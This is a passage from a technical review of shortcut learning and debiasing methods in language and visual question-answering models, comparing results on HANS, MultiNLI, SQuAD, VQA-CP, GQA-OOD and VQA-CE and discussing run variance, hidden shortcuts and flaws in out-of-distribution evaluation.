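| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

For the overlap shortcut, these numbers support the claim that the method keeps standard accuracy. The 8-point gain on HANS is far larger than the variation between runs, and the average on MultiNLI did not change. The product of experts reached the same HANS score with the same kind of model and data, so its 1.5-point loss on MultiNLI was avoidable.

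Part of the gain does not depend on information about overlap. Training a second model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without that information, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%. The remaining errors are concentrated in examples where the heuristic conflicts with the correct label. For the subsequence heuristic, accuracy on these examples rose from 5.6% to 43.0%, still below chance.

The claim does less well with telltale words. Utama and colleagues repeated the comparison with a bias-only model that saw only the hypothesis, and they report accuracy on the full matched MultiNLI test set and on its hard subset. Since about 54% of that test set is easy, the two scores also give an approximate accuracy for the easy examples:

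| Training method | Full test set | Hard | Easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 76.8 | 91 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 85 |
| Learned-Mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 | 80 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.1 | 78.3 | 89 |

Confidence regularisation appears to have had little effect on standard accuracy, but it gained only half as much on hard examples as the product of experts. Its standard accuracy fell by 0.5 points in a comparison that used one run per method, but its five-run average on the development set was 0.3 points above ordinary training. Learned-Mixin almost closed the gap between easy and hard examples, mostly by losing about 11 points on the easy ones.

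On a third task, deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates, every method lowered standard accuracy on the duplicate pairs. Confidence regularisation reduced it from 88.4% to 85.0%, and the product of experts reduced it to 80.8%. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The bias-only model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% for MultiNLI, so most of the flattened targets contained little information about the right answer.

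### How much the scores vary by chance

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer, both of which are usually random. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the conflicting examples of the lexical overlap heuristic ranged from about 5% to 55%. On the pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

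Those conflicting examples make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point difference on them moves the overall score by about 8 points, as much as the best gains in the tables above. A comparison of one ordinary run with one debiased run could therefore show a large improvement, or none, by chance. Averages over five runs are much more reliable. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance with BERT but did not report the spread of their scores, so Learned-Mixin's 1.6-point gain on HANS is weak evidence of an effect.

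The problem persists in *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and tests it on BERT with a product of experts. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7% on MultiNLI and rose from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS. On the conflicting lexical overlap examples it rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs. Ordinary training also gave a HANS score 9 to 10 points lower than in the two earlier papers, although all three used the same size of BERT. Gains are therefore meaningful only when measured against a baseline from the same experiment.

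### Switching to a hidden cue

A real improvement on HANS doesn't show what the model uses instead of overlap. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied this with six artificial datasets with known, planted cues. Each dataset had two shortcuts, and they trained BERT to avoid only one. They then measured how often the model's answer agreed with each shortcut. With two equally common answers, 50% agreement means the shortcut has no influence.

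In one dataset, the model had to distinguish sentence pairs with synonyms from pairs with antonyms. The targeted shortcut was a single word, and the hidden one was whether the two sentences began with the same phrase. After ordinary training, the model's answers agreed with the targeted shortcut 90% of the time and with the hidden one 75% of the time. After training with a product of experts, the figures were about 50% and 100%. Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut rose only from 67.6% to 70.1%. The model had mostly exchanged one shortcut for another, but results on a subset controlled for the targeted shortcut would have made the training look very successful.

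Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six datasets with reweighting and with the product of experts. With confidence regularisation, it rose in three datasets and fell in the other three, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. BERT also failed to learn the hardest tasks with debiasing. On a commonsense task with only one shortcut, accuracy without that shortcut stayed between 50% and 53% with every method.

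These datasets are much simpler than MultiNLI, and their shortcuts are unusually clean. They show that a model can switch shortcuts, but not how often this happened in the HANS experiments. To find out, researchers would need to take a model debiased against overlap and test whether it relies on other cues, such as telltale words. Utama and colleagues tested each debiased model only against the shortcut it targeted.

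### Training on biased examples on purpose

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue against filtering shortcuts out of training data, because subtle cues survive the filtering and become harder to study. They propose instead training on examples that shortcuts can solve and testing on "anti-biased" examples, where the usual patterns fail. In one version, they group examples that a trained network represents similarly, and count an example as anti-biased if its label differs from the most common one in its group. This method doesn't require a list of known shortcuts, but it may also select ambiguous or mislabeled examples.

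They applied this to RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT. The biased part of MultiNLI contained 79% of the training examples:

| Training data | Anti-biased MultiNLI | HANS, aligned | HANS, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 71.9 | 99.8 | 56.5 |
| Random 79% | 71.9 | 99.8 | 55.7 |
| Biased 79% | 50.5 | 99.8 | 2.9 |

The random sample rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Although the model lost almost all of its ability to handle conflicting examples in HANS, its accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%, averaged over three ways of choosing the biased examples.

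Debiasing barely improved accuracy on the anti-biased test. A form of example reweighting raised it from 50.5% to 50.7%, and filtering the training data raised it to 51.4%. Returning a fifth of the missing anti-biased examples to the training set recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Methods that give more weight to anti-biased examples seem to need at least some of them in the training data.

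### What holds for newer models

The RoBERTa-large results also show that a better model can score higher on both test sets. With ordinary training on all of MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on MultiNLI and 78.2% on HANS, higher on both than any version of BERT in the experiments above. But it scored only 56.5% on conflicting HANS examples, compared with 99.8% on aligned ones, so the overlap shortcut was weaker but still present.

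Newer models can still learn a shortcut when the training data favour it strongly enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether sentences from the SST-2 dataset were positive or negative. Singh put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples followed this pattern, accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% (chance level) for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

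Word overlap reduced accuracy less. Singh selected MultiNLI training examples so that overlap indicated the right answer 99% of the time. Llama then scored 95.8% on examples that fit this pattern and 81.1% on a test set in which overlap carried no information about the label.

Singh also tried a training penalty that separates the model's internal representation of the shortcut from that of the task. For overlap, it raised Llama's accuracy on the balanced test from 80.2% to 90.2% with almost no loss on aligned examples. This would be a much better trade-off than those from 2019 and 2020, but it needs replication. The reported gain is exactly 10.0 points for both models on both overlap and capitals. Llama's accuracy on the capitals task before the intervention is 69.6% in this experiment, not 49.0%, perhaps because the training set was five times larger.

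Data written by language models also contains telltale words. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only the hypothesis could do better on such data than always guessing the most common answer. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also worked well on those of other models, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain similar cues.

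*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested much larger models on MultiNLI with the nouns removed. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept between 36% and 56% of their accuracy above chance, while a small RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI kept 72%. The small model also had the highest accuracy on the intact sentences, 87.8% compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o. Part of that lead may come from cues peculiar to the dataset, which would remain after the nouns were removed. But the remaining words can sometimes justify the correct answer, and removing nouns does not test for the overlap heuristic, so these figures do not show how the large models would score on HANS.

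## SQuAD: splitting one validation set by seven heuristics

In *Think Twice* (2024), Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues split an existing question-answering test set to check for seven suspected shortcuts, rather than writing new examples as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. They also trained models to avoid the shortcuts and tested them on other datasets. Often the models improved on either the shortcut check or the other datasets, but not both.

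The test data came from SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The task is extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question about a passage by selecting a stretch of its text. In one example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage describes droplets colliding with "other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". The correct answer to where water droplets collide with ice crystals is "within a cloud".

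The main measure is exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches a human answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Another measure, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. Random guessing gets only about 1% of answers exactly right. Scores far below chance exposed the overlap shortcut on HANS, but a model that follows a shortcut on SQuAD can still score well above chance, so researchers have to compare its scores on two subsets.

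### From a heuristic to two subsets

In the cloud example, the answer comes directly after "ice crystals", which also appears in the question. A model could find it by picking text next to words from the question, without understanding the question. To test for this shortcut, Mikula and colleagues wrote a heuristic, a small program that counts the words between the answer and the nearest question word. They split the 10,570 validation questions at a threshold of seven words, which put 1,651 in the harder subset. The answers there are far from any question word, so a model that relies on the shortcut will usually pick the wrong text.

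The other six heuristics work the same way with other cues, such as the length of the answer or the sentence that contains it. As with other rule-based splits, the two subsets may differ in more than the shortcut.

### How prediction bias works

To compare the subsets, Mikula and colleagues draw 800 questions at random from one of them, measure the model's exact match, and repeat this 100 times. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the score depends on which questions happen to be in the sample. They do the same for the other subset. For each subset they then find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which mark off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the 100 scores. The subset gap, which they call prediction bias, is

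prediction bias = lower quantile of the better subset − upper quantile of the worse subset

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a model's scores run from 82 to 87 on answers near a question word and from 68 to 74 on distant ones. The prediction bias is 82 − 74 = 8, although the middles of the two ranges are 13.5 points apart. With 800 questions per sample and scores at this level, the ranges are usually about this wide, so prediction bias is some 5 or 6 points smaller than the plain difference in accuracy. A bias of zero can therefore hide a difference of several points.

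Mikula and colleagues caution that prediction bias can fall merely because the model got worse on the higher-scoring subset, so they always report it with the score on the lower-scoring subset. They also caution that some of the bias may come from natural difficulty, meaning that one subset's questions would be harder even for a reader who used no shortcut.

For each heuristic, they tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that gave BERT the largest bias. They treat the result as a lower bound because a threshold they did not try might separate the questions better. But picking the largest of many results on the same questions also favours thresholds at which chance has widened the difference, which raises the estimate.

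### What people find difficult

Mikula and colleagues estimated natural difficulty using the answers that several people had given to each validation question. They scored these annotators against one another as if each were a model, calculated their prediction biases, and used the smallest as the human baseline. Reducing a model's bias is meaningful only down to this level. Because the baseline is the smallest human bias, a model slightly above it is not necessarily using a shortcut.

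Rajpurkar and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2016. They sorted questions by how much their grammatical structure differed from that of the sentence containing the answer. Their simple model's scores fell as the difference grew, while human scores stayed level. They suggested that the size of such a fall could help show whether a model generalises in the right way.

For the seven heuristics, BERT and the human annotators had these prediction biases:

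| What the heuristic measures | Questions in the harder subset | BERT | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 3,124 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 1,651 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Similarity of question and answer, with rare words counting more | 954 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 5,006 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
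| Number of words shared by question and passage | 3,281 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1,672 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence in which the answer appears | not given | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Answer length has the largest bias for BERT, but people have a slightly larger one, so it is no evidence of a shortcut. Longer answers leave more room for disagreement about where they begin and end. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between people were disagreements of this kind, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Word distance is a much better candidate for a shortcut, because it made a large difference to BERT and almost none to people.

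As with HANS, stronger models relied less on the shortcut, here word distance, and were also more accurate. BERT had a bias of 8.6 and scored 70.7% on the harder subset, while RoBERTa-Large had a bias of 4.8 and scored 82.4%. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had a bias of 1.9 and scored 83.0%.

### What debiasing changed

Mikula and colleagues then trained BERT to avoid each shortcut in turn, leaving out answer position because it showed no bias. They used Learned-Mixin and confidence regularisation, both described above, which reduce how much the model learns from examples that a bias-only model can solve. Their simple baseline was resampling, which repeats training examples from the smaller subset until both subsets are the same size.

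The averages below cover the six shortcuts, with each model measured on the shortcut it was meant to avoid. The last column gives the average change in F1 on three out-of-distribution datasets.

| Training method | Average bias | Average score, worse subset | Word distance: bias | Word distance: worse subset | OOD change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.7 | 75.1 | 8.6 | 70.7 | – |
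| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | 6.7 | 69.2 | −0.45 |
| Learned-Mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | 9.3 | 69.9 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | 9.7 | 71.6 | +2.33 |

Learned-Mixin ranks best on average bias, but its score on the worse subset fell for five of the six shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues report that it also often lowered standard accuracy, as Clark and colleagues had found. It did not reduce the bias from word distance, the clearest shortcut of the six.

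Most of Learned-Mixin's advantage came from answer length, where the bias fell from 12.5 to 0.9. The score on the worse subset rose by only 1.4 points, so the gap must have narrowed mostly by levelling down, with the score on the better subset falling by about 10 points. The human bias is 13.6, so a model that does equally well on long and short answers is probably failing on short answers it should get right. With answer length excluded, Learned-Mixin reduced the average bias only from 3.1 to 2.6, while resampling reduced it to 2.1.

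Resampling was the only method that reduced the bias for all six shortcuts, but it lowered the score on the worse subset for four of them. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied this kind of rebalancing by training BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varying the share on which a shortcut fails. When the shortcut of looking in the first sentence failed on 70% of the training questions, BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. Above 70%, scores fell on the questions where it works.

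Rebalancing was less effective against two other shortcuts: looking in the sentence most similar to the question, and picking the only name of the right type. At almost every share, the model still did better on questions where these shortcuts worked. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that rebalancing alone is not enough for such shortcuts. But they had no human baseline, so part of the remaining gap could be because the other questions are naturally harder.

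Confidence regularisation shows the opposite pattern to levelling down. When Mikula and colleagues applied it to word distance, the bias rose by 1.1 points, but the score on the worse subset also rose, by 0.9. The model improved on both subsets, but more on the one where the shortcut works. Its average F1 on the OOD datasets rose by 2.8 points. That gain alone could suggest that the model had stopped using the shortcut, but the prediction bias provides no evidence of this.

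These comparisons are rough because Mikula and colleagues trained each model once. A change of 1.1 points could be chance, though a large fall in reliance would still be clear. The results also depend on the bias-only models. Clark and colleagues had used a simple measure of word similarity for question answering, whereas Mikula and colleagues trained a separate BERT on the easier subset for each shortcut. These BERT models often gave probabilities close to 1, which leaves the main model almost nothing to learn from those examples, so the researchers scaled the probabilities down. They tuned the settings on the word-distance shortcut and kept them for the others, so Learned-Mixin might do better with more careful tuning.

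### Effects on shortcuts that were not the target

Training against one shortcut often changed the bias for others. When Mikula and colleagues used Learned-Mixin against name matching, the bias for names fell by 2.5 points, to zero, but the bias for word distance rose by 3.8. When they used it against subject position, the bias rose for subject position itself and for every other shortcut except answer position, where it stayed at zero.

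The bias for word distance rose most consistently when models were trained against other shortcuts. It increased in 13 of the 15 such models, which came from applying three methods to each of the five other shortcuts. Many of these increases were below one point and could each be noise, but so many in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Ravichander and colleagues saw BERT switch to a hidden shortcut on artificial datasets, and these results suggest that something similar can happen on a real one.

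Targeting one shortcut sometimes reduced the bias for another. When Learned-Mixin targeted answer length, it also reduced the bias for question–answer similarity by 2.0 points. Confidence regularisation slightly reduced the bias for answer length whichever shortcut it targeted.

### When two datasets share a shortcut

Researchers commonly judge debiasing by OOD scores, which assumes that a shortcut learned from one dataset will fail on another. But if the other dataset has the same shortcut, a model can raise its OOD score by relying on it more. Suppose 80% of the answers in an OOD dataset are near a word from the question. A model that scores 80 on these and 60 on the rest has an overall score of 76. If an intervention changes the two scores to 84 and 56, the overall score rises to 78.4, although the model now relies more on the shortcut and does worse on questions where the shortcut fails.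 Likewise, an intervention that reduces reliance on the shortcut can lower the OOD score.

To find out whether question-answering datasets share shortcuts, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large separately on NaturalQuestions (questions typed into a search engine), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and AdversarialQA (questions that people wrote to fool a model), then tested it on the SQuAD subsets. For word distance, the bias was 4.8 after training on SQuAD, 5.2 after TriviaQA, 3.6 after NaturalQuestions and 1.7 after AdversarialQA. The human level is 0.3, so the model seems to learn this shortcut to some degree from all four datasets.

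TriviaQA increased the bias for every shortcut that the SQuAD model had learned. The bias for answer length rose from 10.9 to 43.2, an increase so large that it may partly reflect different conventions about how much text to include in an answer.

Most of the OOD change in the debiasing experiment came from NaturalQuestions. Learned-Mixin lost 13.9 points on that dataset and 1.9 on TriviaQA, while confidence regularisation gained 5.9 and 1.3. Both methods lost only 0.2 points on AdversarialQA, whose questions were written to be difficult for models. Learned-Mixin's average loss across the three datasets was 5.31 points.

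### Ranking models by OOD score and by shortcut

A follow-up paper, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), tested more directly whether OOD scores reveal reliance on shortcuts. It ranked ten models by their scores on several datasets and by their reliance on five of the SQuAD shortcuts. Five of the models were among the thirty most downloaded for question answering on Hugging Face, and together had over 2.4 million downloads a month. The researchers trained the other five to cover the most popular model families.

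They measured reliance by the relative drop in accuracy from the better subset to the worse one, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as 10%. As before, they used bootstrapping to get a cautious estimate. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

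The middle column below compares each dataset's ranking with the average ranking by shortcut reliance. The last column gives the average relative drop on SQuAD for a RoBERTa-Large model trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 | 3.17 |
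| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

One table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA, but the published ranks yield 0.81. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so two or three pairs account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.81. That is too few to conclude that TriviaQA reveals shortcuts better than the ordinary validation set does. The low values are more informative. A τ of 0.09 means that NaturalQuestions and the shortcut ranking agreed on little more than half of the pairs, about as often as two random orderings would. Most of the OOD gains and losses in the debiasing experiment come from NaturalQuestions, so they are even weaker evidence about shortcuts.

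Choosing a model by its OOD score can therefore mislead, to a degree that depends on the shortcut. T5-Large ranked first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the model least reliant on the shortcuts. Most of that difference came from answer length, which is hard for people too, and T5-Large had the smallest drop of all ten models on word distance. Štefánik and colleagues did not correct for the human baseline, so their averages combine the effects of shortcuts and natural difficulty.

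Shared shortcuts cannot fully explain these rankings. If they did, the datasets that teach the strongest shortcuts would rank models worst. SearchQA fits this pattern, but the TriviaQA model relied on shortcuts almost as much, and TriviaQA had the highest τ. NaturalQuestions had the lowest τ, though its model relied on shortcuts about as much as the SQuAD model did. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so scores on them may partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar text.

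The other rankings probably agree so well because stronger models tend both to score higher and to rely less on shortcuts. Even the SQuAD validation set, which contains all the shortcuts, ranks models much as the shortcut measure does. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in many cases a model's standard score alone determined its OOD score. Training methods meant to improve robustness brought no significant gain. An OOD score can thus be a fair guide to shortcut reliance when models differ in ability, but still be weak evidence of whether an intervention on one model has reduced its reliance on a shortcut.

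## Visual question answering: when the controlled score becomes the target

On SQuAD, OOD scores were weak evidence about shortcuts, partly because other datasets can contain the same shortcuts. VQA-CP, a visual question answering dataset, avoids this weakness because it is designed to make the most obvious shortcut fail. It became the standard OOD test for the task, and scores on it rose steadily, but much of the rise came from exploiting how the test set differs from the training set.

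In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the dog?", usually by choosing from a list of a thousand or more answers. Models can often guess from the wording alone because some answers are much more common than others, a pattern researchers call a language prior. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that mostly answered "2" to questions beginning with "how many" and "white" to questions about colour.

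On the first large VQA dataset, a model that saw only the question scored 48.2%, compared with 61.0% for the best tested model that used images. The second version, VQA v2, makes answers harder to guess from the question alone by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. The question-only model still scored 43.0% on it.

### How VQA-CP changes the priors

Agrawal and colleagues kept the photographs and questions of VQA v2 and changed only which examples are for training and which for testing. They pooled the existing training and validation sets, then grouped questions that had the same first few words and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in one group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog is in another. Each group went entirely to training or entirely to the test set. The name stands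 for "changing priors", because an answer that is common for a type of question in training should never be correct for that type in the test. (They also re-split the first VQA dataset, but the VQA-CP figures here are for the version made from VQA v2.)

A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should therefore score zero. It scored 8.8%, because the people who wrote the answers sometimes disagreed. Nearly every test example conflicts with this rule. The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% on VQA v2 to 16.0% on VQA-CP. The accuracy of SAN, a widely used model that also uses the image, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%.

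Agrawal and colleagues also built a model called GVQA, which recognises what is in the image separately from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 6.3 points higher than SAN on VQA-CP (31.3%) and 3.8 points lower on VQA v2 (48.2%). Almost all of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. On questions that called for neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number, it rose only from 21.7% to 22.1%.

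### Three flaws in how researchers used the test

Many later methods scored higher than GVQA. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers had obtained these scores and called the result an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Most methods relied on knowledge of how the test set was built. Because each combination of question type and answer is assigned to either the training set or the test set, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. If "no" is the usual training answer to questions beginning "Is there a", "yes" is the usual test answer. A method that steers a model away from common training answers will therefore steer it towards correct test answers, whether or not the model uses the image. There is no reason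 to expect this inversion outside the benchmark.

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers also used the test set to adjust settings and decide when to stop training. These choices have a very large effect on accuracy on yes-or-no and number questions, so a method can end up exploiting the inversion even if nobody designed it to.

The remaining flaw is in how researchers measured standard accuracy. They usually retrained the model on VQA v2, so the two published scores came from two different copies of the model. In VQA v2, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, so a method that inverts the training frequencies changes little. The retrained copy can therefore do well on ordinary data even if the copy trained on VQA-CP does badly.

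### What random answers and random images can score

To measure what retraining hides, Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 examples from the VQA-CP training set. These examples have the same answer frequencies as the training data, so they serve as a standard test set for the same trained model. The team then scored several methods that were meant to be simple or even useless.

One method ignores the image and samples each answer as often as it appears in training for that type of question. An inverted version samples rare answers more often than common ones. If annotators answered "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, it answers "yes" 90% of the time. Another method trains a model normally but always discards its highest-scoring answer at test time.

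The most serious candidate resembles published debiasing methods. During training, it also pairs each question with a random image and penalises the model for giving the original answer a high score, since the image no longer supports it. In VQA-CP, this mostly penalises common training answers. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Method | Held-out training data | VQA-CP test | VQA v2, after retraining |
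|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.73 | 38.82 | 59.93 |
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 31.98 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 27.52 |
| Favourite answer discarded | 30.90 | 40.61 | 31.84 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 59.22 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 57.24 |

Inverted random answers scored slightly higher on the VQA-CP test than GVQA, a model designed to make better use of the image. They were right on 83.3% of yes-or-no questions and 49.3% of number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. They scored almost zero on all other questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

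With λ = 12, training with random images beat every published method in the comparison, the best of which scored 52.0% overall. Compared with ordinary training, it scored 16.6 points higher on the test and 10.5 points lower on the held-out data. Retraining on VQA v2, the usual check, shows a loss of only 2.7 points.

Most of that gain also disappears when yes-or-no and number questions are left out. On the other questions, the test score rose by only a quarter of a point and held-out accuracy fell by 5.2 points. With λ = 5, the test score on these questions rose by 2.0 points and held-out accuracy fell by 2.3. Teney and colleagues think a setting like this may bring a real improvement, but anyone selecting by the overall test score would choose λ = 12.

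They recommend scoring the same trained model on both held-out data and the test, and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes-or-no nor numbers. A simple classifier can tell which kind of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy, so researchers could otherwise tune a model on the harder questions, use inverted guesses for the rest, and get a very high score.

### Training attention on the wrong regions

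Some methods seemed less open to this criticism because they trained models to base their answers on the right part of the image. HINT uses maps of where people looked to find the answer, and SCR uses people's written explanations. Both reward a model when its answer depends more on the regions these annotations mark as relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random ones.

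| Regions used in training | HINT: VQA-CP | HINT: VQA v2 | SCR: VQA-CP | SCR: VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 59.4 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

The model without any of this training scored 40.1% on VQA-CP and 64.4% on VQA v2. Every version gained 8 or 9 points on VQA-CP and lost about 3 to 5 on VQA v2. The VQA-CP scores, averaged over five runs, differ by at most 0.2 points between kinds of region.

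Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helps by making the model forget the common answers. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. To test this explanation, they replaced the regions with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this penalty to only 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CP test set.

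HINT and SCR may also have improved accuracy because of which questions were annotated. Teney and colleagues point out that these questions are a biased sample, whose answers resemble those in the test set more closely than answers in the rest of the training data do. Training further on that sample might help regardless of which regions the model learns to use. But the penalty requires no annotations, and applying it to the entire training set still gave 48.2%, so a gain of this size doesn't require a biased sample.

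Models trained with relevant regions relied on such regions more often than the other versions did, although even with HINT, only about 30% of correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. This difference did not show in the VQA-CP scores. A controlled score can therefore rise by 8 points without better use of the image, and it may not reflect an improvement in image use when there is one.

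### GQA-OOD: common and rare answers

One way to repair the evaluation is to divide only the test data, so that a single trained model gets both scores. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) does this with GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million automatically generated questions about real photographs. The resulting benchmark, GQA-OOD, also has a validation set divided in the same way, so researchers can choose their settings without using the test set.

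They grouped questions by type and subject, such as the colour of roses, and kept the groups with the most uneven answers. An answer is in the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in its group, and in the head otherwise. Suppose 100 questions about the colour of roses have the answers red (60), white (25), pink (10) and blue (5). The average is 25, so the cut-off is 30, which puts red in the head and the other three in the tail. Red could be a tail answer in the group about violets.

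The subset gap in GQA-OOD is relative to tail accuracy:

relative gap = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy

A standard model called BUTD scored 49.1% on the head and 42.1% on the tail. The difference is 7.0 points, a relative gap of 16.6% (7.0 / 42.1).

Kervadec and colleagues checked that tail accuracy responds to priors by training BUTD on two versions of the GQA training data, one balanced to reduce the priors and one not. With the unbalanced version, overall accuracy on the validation data was only 1.4% lower in relative terms, while tail accuracy was 7.7% to 25.7% lower, depending on how rare an answer had to be to count as part of the tail. They also tested a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Rare answers are therefore not much harder to predict when a model has correct information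 about the image, and the gap in other models probably arises when they recognize objects poorly and default to the common answer.

The two scores can rank models differently. Of two models, MCAN scored higher overall (50.8% compared with 50.2%), but BAN4 scored higher on the tail (47.2% compared with 46.5%) and had a smaller relative gap (9.9% compared with 14.8%). Each model's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about half a point, so a reversal this small may be due to chance.

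The results for debiasing are much clearer. Kervadec and colleagues applied three methods to BUTD: the product of experts and Learned-Mixin, both described above, and RUBi, which adds a question-only branch during training and removes it for testing.

| Training method | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD head | GQA-OOD tail | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.1 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
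| RUBi | 44.2 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 12.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 52.0 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 11.5 |

Learned-Mixin has the best VQA-CP score and the smallest relative gap, yet it lost about 10 points on rare answers and 13 on common ones. All three methods narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy on common answers, not by raising it on rare ones. Keeping RUBi's question-only branch at test time brought accuracy on rare answers back to 42.1%, the same as with ordinary training. In GQA, the bias-only part of the product of experts and Learned-Mixin used answer frequencies for narrow groups of questions, such as those about the colour of roses, rather than for broad question types. Removing that much information may explain part of the large losses.

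### VQA-CE: rules that combine words and objects

GQA-OOD and VQA-CP define the shortcut by the question and its usual answers, but a model can also use simple cues from the image. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture shows a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". This rule fails for "What sport field is in the background?" when the field behind the player is for soccer. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* presents VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), a benchmark for such shortcuts.

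The researchers first listed, for every VQA v2 training example, the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then searched for combinations of words and objects that often occurred with the same answer. A combination became a rule if it appeared in about eight or more training examples and predicted the right answer at least 30% of the time. After they removed redundant rules, about 1.12 million remained, about 90% of which combined words with objects.

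They applied these rules to the 214,354 questions in the VQA v2 validation set. The Counterexamples subset contains the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The Easy subset contains the 147,681 questions for which at least one matching rule is right, and the remaining 3,375 match no rule. A classifier that combined the rules scored 61.1% on Easy and, by construction, zero on Counterexamples. Part of any accuracy gap between the two subsets comes from the difference in question types described earlier.

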